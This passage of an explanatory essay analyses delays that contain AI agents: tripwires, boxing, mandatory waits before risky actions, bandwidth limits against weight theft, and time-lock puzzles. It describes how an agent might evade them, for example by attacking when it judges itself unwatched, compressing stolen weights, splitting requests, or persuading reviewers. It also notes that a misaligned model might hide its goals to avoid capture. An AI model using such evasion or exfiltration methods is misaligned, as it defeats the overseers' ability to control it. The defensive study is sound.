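Operators can make this worse by trusting a capable agent with more permissions. Anthropic compares its model to a seasoned mountain guide, who may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice would because the guide leads harder climbs. Verma and Tkeshelashvili reject the comparison, arguing that aircraft passengers are a closer match than clients who choose their own mountain. Whichever comparison is better, an agent with more permissions has fewer barriers between it and anything valuable.

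The remedy is to make D and R depend on things the agent's skill can't change. If the sensor is on separate hardware and the switch is automatic, k affects only P, and the defence in the example again holds up to a factor of four. It still fails against an agent that finds a new method and gets through in three minutes.

### Whether imperfect confinement is worth having

Bostrom groups such measures under capability control, which limits what an AI can do rather than choosing what it wants. "Boxing", which confines an AI to an environment where it can't do harm, supplies P, and tripwires supply D and R. According to a summary of his argument by IEET, a think tank, he holds that control of either kind has to be in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may be impossible to constrain. *Superintelligence 13*, notes from a reading group on the book, says that boxing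 and tripwires "seem to just stall a superintelligence". It compares this to slowing down AI research, which helps in the short term while people look for something better, and adds that even this may be too pessimistic.

Roman Yampolskiy, who co-wrote the *Guidelines*, is similarly doubtful about the long run. He and his co-authors call containment a tool for testing an AI until it has safer goals, not a long-term solution. They also quote the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who goes further and calls confinement "intrinsically impractical". The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes an "uncontrollability camp" and notes that nobody has rigorously proved that AI can be safely controlled, though many scholars believe it can be in practice.

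An imperfect barrier can still protect against a moderately perceptive agent, because the agent can't reliably tell when it is unwatched. Suppose that a monitor watches 95% of an agent's opportunities to attack, and that the agent can tell with 90% accuracy whether it is being watched. Of all opportunities, it correctly judges 4.5% to be unwatched (0.05 × 0.9) and wrongly judges another 9.5% to be unwatched (0.95 × 0.1). If it attacks only when it believes itself unwatched, it is wrong about two times in three. At 99.9% accuracy it would be wrong about one time in fifty, so an extremely perceptive agent's uncertainty provides almost no protection.

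An agent that can't rehearse may also fail at its first attempt, and may get no second one. If it gains G from success and loses L from capture, an attempt benefits it on average only when its chance of success exceeds L/(G + L). If L is nine times G, the threshold is 90%, so a barrier that the agent could probably break might still deter it. But the threshold falls towards zero for an agent that expects its developer to replace it next week, because L is then small. Deterrence also leaves the defender with less information about the agent. Anthropic notes that a misaligned model might in principle decide that it can't risk being caught and so never act, in which case a clean record would be weak evidence about its goals.

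A capable agent may still have uneven skills, which is a further reason for hope. Babcock and colleagues give the example of Deep Blue, which played chess at a superhuman level and could do nothing else. An agent that writes brilliant exploits may misjudge what a tired engineer will find suspicious, and to get past a defence with several different parts, it must be good at defeating each one. *Option control*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds it worryingly plausible, but not fully obvious, that only another superintelligent agent could stop a superintelligent one. It concludes that limiting what such an AI can do still deserves study, even if people must also shape its goals.

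Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides assume different attackers. The doubters assume an AI that exceeds people at everything, for as long as it exists. The reasons for hope apply to an AI that is superhuman at some things and confined for a limited time, which is the kind operators will have to contain first.

A delay can still do harm if operators mistake it for lasting protection. *AI Safety*, by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, questions whether safety measures reduce the danger at all. A barrier could increase the danger by holding against several generations of weaker agents, until its operators trust it and give the next agent more computers, more permissions and more important work. When the barrier fails, the agent can use these to do more harm. Operators can reduce this risk by retesting the barrier with the strongest agent available before each increase in access,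 and by not treating the years it held against weaker agents as evidence that it will hold against stronger ones.

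## Delays that do not depend on the attacker's skill

Most barriers delay an attacker by being difficult, but one that opens only at a set time delays every attacker equally, whatever their skill. Such a fixed delay could provide a protection time, P, that no test team needs to measure. Physical limits and long calculations can have a similar effect. All of these delays still depend on assumptions, mostly about which route the attacker takes.

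### The bank time lock

By the 1870s, according to *A brief history of the time lock industry*, only the most experienced burglars could open a good safe before the owner arrived in the morning. Robbers therefore began to kidnap people who knew the combination. A 1938 article in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers, describes robbers who followed a bank official home, broke in after midnight and burned his feet with a lamp until he told them the combination. Stronger steel did not help, because anyone with the combination could open the door in seconds.

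On a Sunday morning in October 1878, masked burglars handcuffed the janitor of a New York bank and his wife and forced him to give up the vault's keys and combination. This made the vault door's protection time, P, practically zero. The burglars then spent three hours opening an inner safe with tools and took nearly three million dollars in securities and money, according to the New-York Tribune report in *Manhattan Savings Institution (New York, NY)*.

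James Sargent was an American lock maker whose 1868 lock, now at the Hagley Museum, could require two people with different combinations to open the safe together, but a gang could kidnap both. In 1873 he used lock parts and two kitchen clocks to build a lock that nobody could open before the set time, and in May 1874 he fitted it to a bank vault in Morrison, Illinois (Safeguard Safes' *The origins of the S&G time lock*).

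When closing the vault, an employee sets the clock for the number of hours until the next opening. In Sargent's first model, the clock blocked the fence, a part that has to move before a combination lock will open (*Sargent & Greenleaf, Rochester, New York*). Even the right combination could not open the lock until the clock released the fence.

*The Glory Of American Locks*, in Invention & Technology, gives Friday evening to Monday morning as an example of a time lock setting. A lock set this way stays shut through Schwartau's 64-hour weekend and releases the door just as the staff return.

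No threat, bribe or argument can make a cashier open a time-locked vault early, because the cashier is unable to. The lock therefore works as well against a persuasive AI agent as against a man with a gun. But it protects the cashier only if the robbers believe that the cashier can't open it. When a gang raided the bank at Northfield, Minnesota, in 1876, the acting cashier, Joseph Lee Heywood, insisted that he couldn't open the time lock. The robbers killed him and left with $26.70. The safe, which held $15,000, was unlocked, according to the OCC, the American regulator of national banks. Heywood's bluff saved the money. The lock caused no delay, because a time lock works only after somebody has set it.

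Robbers got around the time lock by blowing safes open with dynamite. The lock fixed how long anyone had to wait to open the door, but the time needed to break through the steel still depended on the attacker's tools. The Hatton Garden burglars likewise went through the vault's wall.

### A wait before an action takes effect

The modern equivalent is a mandatory wait before a high-stakes action. Suppose an AI agent asks to delete a company's backups. A separate system records the request, notifies the staff and carries out the deletion 24 hours later unless somebody cancels it. RAND's report on securing AI models (2024) lists enforced "time-buffered review" among the measures needed against leading state-backed hackers.

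If W is the length of the wait, the defence holds when

W > D + R

The agent's skill no longer affects P. The defender in the earlier example needed 45 minutes for detection and reaction against the agent three times as good as the testers. If a clock fixes P at 60 minutes, the defender has 15 minutes to spare. The automatic notice also shortens D if the agent can't suppress it.

The rule should let people cancel a request but never speed it up. Suppose five people review requests and the agent has an independent 20% chance of persuading each of them. If any one reviewer can approve the action early, the agent's chance of getting early approval is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If nobody can approve it early and any one reviewer can cancel it, the agent must persuade all five, and its chance falls to 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. The second figure is optimistic because reviewers who read the same misleading explanation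 may all make the same mistake.

A mandatory wait helps only if somebody reads the request before the wait ends. If an agent submits 1,000 requests a day and staff can read only 50, 95% go unread and are carried out anyway. The system could drop unread requests, but legitimate ones would then fail too. An agent might also split a large deletion into pieces too small to trigger the wait. Or it might break into the storage machine and delete the files there, since the wait applies only to requests that reach the system enforcing it.

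### Limits on outbound data

A model's weights can fill terabytes, and a thief has to get all of that out of the data centre. If the operator limits how fast data can leave, the theft takes a minimum time. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, state the principle simply: if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 GB, whatever their method. The time needed is

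time = size ÷ (compression × rate per channel × number of channels)

where compression is the factor by which the thief shrinks the files first. For a model of 1,000 GB and a limit of 10 GB a day:

| Case | Data to send | Total rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel, no compression | 1,000 GB | 10 GB a day | 100 days |
| Fourfold compression | 250 GB | 10 GB a day | 25 days |
| Fourfold compression and an unmonitored second channel at the same rate | 250 GB | 20 GB a day | 12.5 days |
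| The same, but the second channel carries 1,000 GB a day | 250 GB | 1,010 GB a day | 6 hours |

If detection took 14 days, the median that Mandiant reports, the defender in the second row would have 11 days left to respond. In the third row, the thief would have finished a day and a half before anybody noticed.

The limit can run on machines other than those that hold the weights. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* suggests that it might protect the weights even if an attacker completely controlled the machines holding them, and that it would be relatively simple to enforce. Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It expects eventually to set limits so low that stealing the weights before being detected would be very hard. It also reports that introducing the controls had the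 side benefit of forcing it to learn how data was leaving its systems.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and thought legitimate users would hardly notice them, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. RAND nevertheless includes hardware-enforced limits at the fourth of its five security levels, where it no longer relies on software alone at critical points.

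### How far a model can shrink

The delay still depends partly on the attacker's skill, because an attacker who is good at compression can shorten it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that existing methods compress a model by up to about four times because the result has to run efficiently. A thief can compress the files much further and then retrain the model to repair it. They claim 16- to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs", enough to cut a theft from months to days. In the example above, 16-fold compression would reduce the 100 days to just over six.

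The test results support the lower end of that range better than the upper end. Brown and colleagues compressed a 1.5-billion-weight model about 14-fold, storing it in 1.15 bits per weight instead of the usual 16. After retraining, its score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. At 28-fold compression it scored 48.4%. A 7-billion-weight model dropped from 70.5% to 61.2% at sevenfold compression, though it received only a twentieth as much retraining. The suggestion that a 70-billion-weight model might withstand 160-fold compression is based on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, which doesn't show that the model would still work well.

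A defender should still base the calculation on the model's compressed size and leave a margin for better compression methods later. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3–10% harder to compress. Brown and colleagues prefer hidden marks in the weights that would identify a stolen copy, but those marks don't delay the theft.

Brown and colleagues estimate that, under their assumptions about the attacker's access, stealing the model from a text-only service the size of GPT-4's would take 6,000 days without compression and 188 days with 32-fold compression. If each customer also receives one image a day, the times fall to 118 days and under four days. They assume a constant 0.1% chance of detection per day, so in the text-only case the thief would have a 0.2% chance of escaping notice without compression and an 83% chance with it. They acknowledge that heavier traffic might attract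 more attention, but their formula does not account for this.

### Leaving room for customers

A limit has to let through all the data customers are supposed to receive. Brown and colleagues assume ten pages of text per customer per day, or about 30 kilobytes. A limit of 10 GB a day would then serve 333,000 customers. It would serve only about 6,500 if each also received an image, and eight if each also received half an hour of speech and half an hour of video. A text service with 100 million daily customers would need 3,000 GB a day, and at that rate an attacker could send out an uncompressed 1,000 GB model in eight hours.

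Defenders can use compression too, because text compresses more easily than weights. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues adapted small language models to particular topics and used them to compress chatbot answers to about a tenth of their size. The service above could then run on 300 GB a day, which would extend the delay from eight hours to more than three days.

They also tried a more extreme setup, in which a small model outside the protected area asks a large model inside it ten yes-or-no questions, and only the answers leave. On easier tests, the small model then solved 23% to 72% of the problems that the large model had solved and the small one had not. When the small model answered its own questions instead, it solved 19% on the test where it had scored 23%, and 67% on the test where it had scored 72%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the extra thinking, and very little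 from the large model's answers.

A defender can also check outgoing answers for hidden data by comparing them with what the model should have produced. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that such checks would lengthen the theft of a 1,000 GB model from about one day to more than 200 days, by which time the model might be out of date. The estimate applies to a thief who stays below the level the checks can detect, so the defender still has to turn the checks into a usable alarm.

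Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found this harder than it sounds. When they applied the earlier checks as a simple alarm, it missed one type of attack entirely and went off on nearly all harmless traffic. Their own alarm adds up weak evidence over many answers and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, if normal traffic stays like the traffic used to set it. It caught that type of attack within a median of 6 to 14 answers on all four models tested. A better-informed attacker who leaked very little at a time could still escape notice for at least 250 answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that checking can narrow the channel but cannot close it, since a model has to answer its users. (Warr, who works at Anthropic, is also an author of both papers led by Rinberg.)

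Limits on outbound data protect the weights because the weights are large. Under a limit of 10 GB a day, a 100-kilobyte file of passwords can be sent out in less than a second. RAND (2026) notes that the ideas behind a model's design can leak through conversation, so a limit based on size doesn't protect those ideas.

### Delays made of arithmetic

A calculation can also impose a delay if nobody knows how to shorten it. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the time-lock puzzle in 1996 as a way to send a message into the future. The person setting the puzzle multiplies two large secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and publishes n and a number of steps, t. The solver starts with 2 and repeats one operation t times. Rivest described it to WHDH, a Boston television station: "Multiply a number by itself, divide by a third number and take the remainder." The result is

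w = 2^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The number w unlocks the message.

If p = 11 and q = 23, then n = 253. Starting from 2, the first three squarings give 4, 16 and 256, and 256 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 253. The next two give 9 and 81, and after ten squarings the remainder is 71. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so the whole job is sequential in the sense of Amdahl's law, and a million copies of an agent would take as long as one.

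The setter has a shortcut because anyone who knows p and q can use Euler's theorem to replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). In this example, dividing 1,024 by 220 leaves 144, and 2¹⁴⁴ mod 253 is also 71. The shortcut saves nothing for ten squarings, but for trillions it reduces the work to a few thousand multiplications.

In 1999 Rivest set LCS35, a puzzle that takes about 80 trillion squarings to solve, for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. He expected it to last about 35 years. A cryptography blogger wrote in ScienceBlogs in 2019 that he had been wrong to predict, as late as 2017, that nobody would solve it before 2033. Rivest's slides at MIT CSAIL list two solutions.

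| Solver | Date of solution | Method | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer | 15 April 2019 | Software | 3 years 3 months |
| Cryptophage, a team from several organisations | 10 May 2019 | Chips configured for the task | 2 months |

MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* reports that Fabrot took three and a half years. Fabrot and Cryptophage both did all the squarings, as the puzzle's design requires. Fabrot's computer managed about 780,000 a second and Cryptophage's chips about 15 million, so better equipment made the delay almost 20 times shorter within the same year. The puzzle fixes the number of steps, but a capable attacker may be able to build a machine that does each step faster.

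A cautious defender would calculate P from the fastest step any machine could take. If nobody can square a 600-digit number in less than a billionth of a second, the 80 trillion squarings would take at least 22 hours, far less than the intended 35 years. Rivest has since set a replacement puzzle, which he expects to last at least 15 years (MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*).

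Rivest's earlier estimate for another problem was much further off. In 1977 he, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published an encrypted message that anyone could read after finding the two prime factors of a 129-digit number, now called RSA-129. Rivest estimated that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years. About 600 volunteers with about 1,600 computers factored it in eight months, finishing in April 1994. Computers had become faster, the volunteers used a factoring method that Carl Pomerance had invented in 1981, and they could divide most of the work among their machines.

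A new method could defeat LCS35 too, because anyone who factors its modulus n can use the setter's shortcut. Nobody has proved that factoring has to be slow, or that no other shortcut exists.

### Ways around a fixed delay

Only the limit on outbound data applies to every attacker, and only if it covers every way out. Brown and colleagues exclude one such route from their analysis, an insider who copies the weights to a USB drive. The other delays slow only an attacker who goes through the intended channel, whether that is the vault door, the request system or the long calculation.

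An operator therefore has to compare the fixed delay with the quickest way around it. If deleting the backups by request takes 24 hours, but an agent can break into the storage machine in 40 minutes, P is 40 minutes. A more capable agent may break in faster, even though it cannot shorten the 24-hour delay.

The fixed delay also applies to honest users. A banker who needs cash on Saturday has to wait until Monday, and a company that holds every security update for 24 hours leaves known flaws open for another day. An emergency override would solve both problems, but robbers could then kidnap the person who holds it, and an AI agent could try to persuade that person to use it. Operators can avoid many of these problems by requiring the wait only for actions that are hard to undo and seldom urgent, such as deleting backups, and by letting staff stop an agent immediately.
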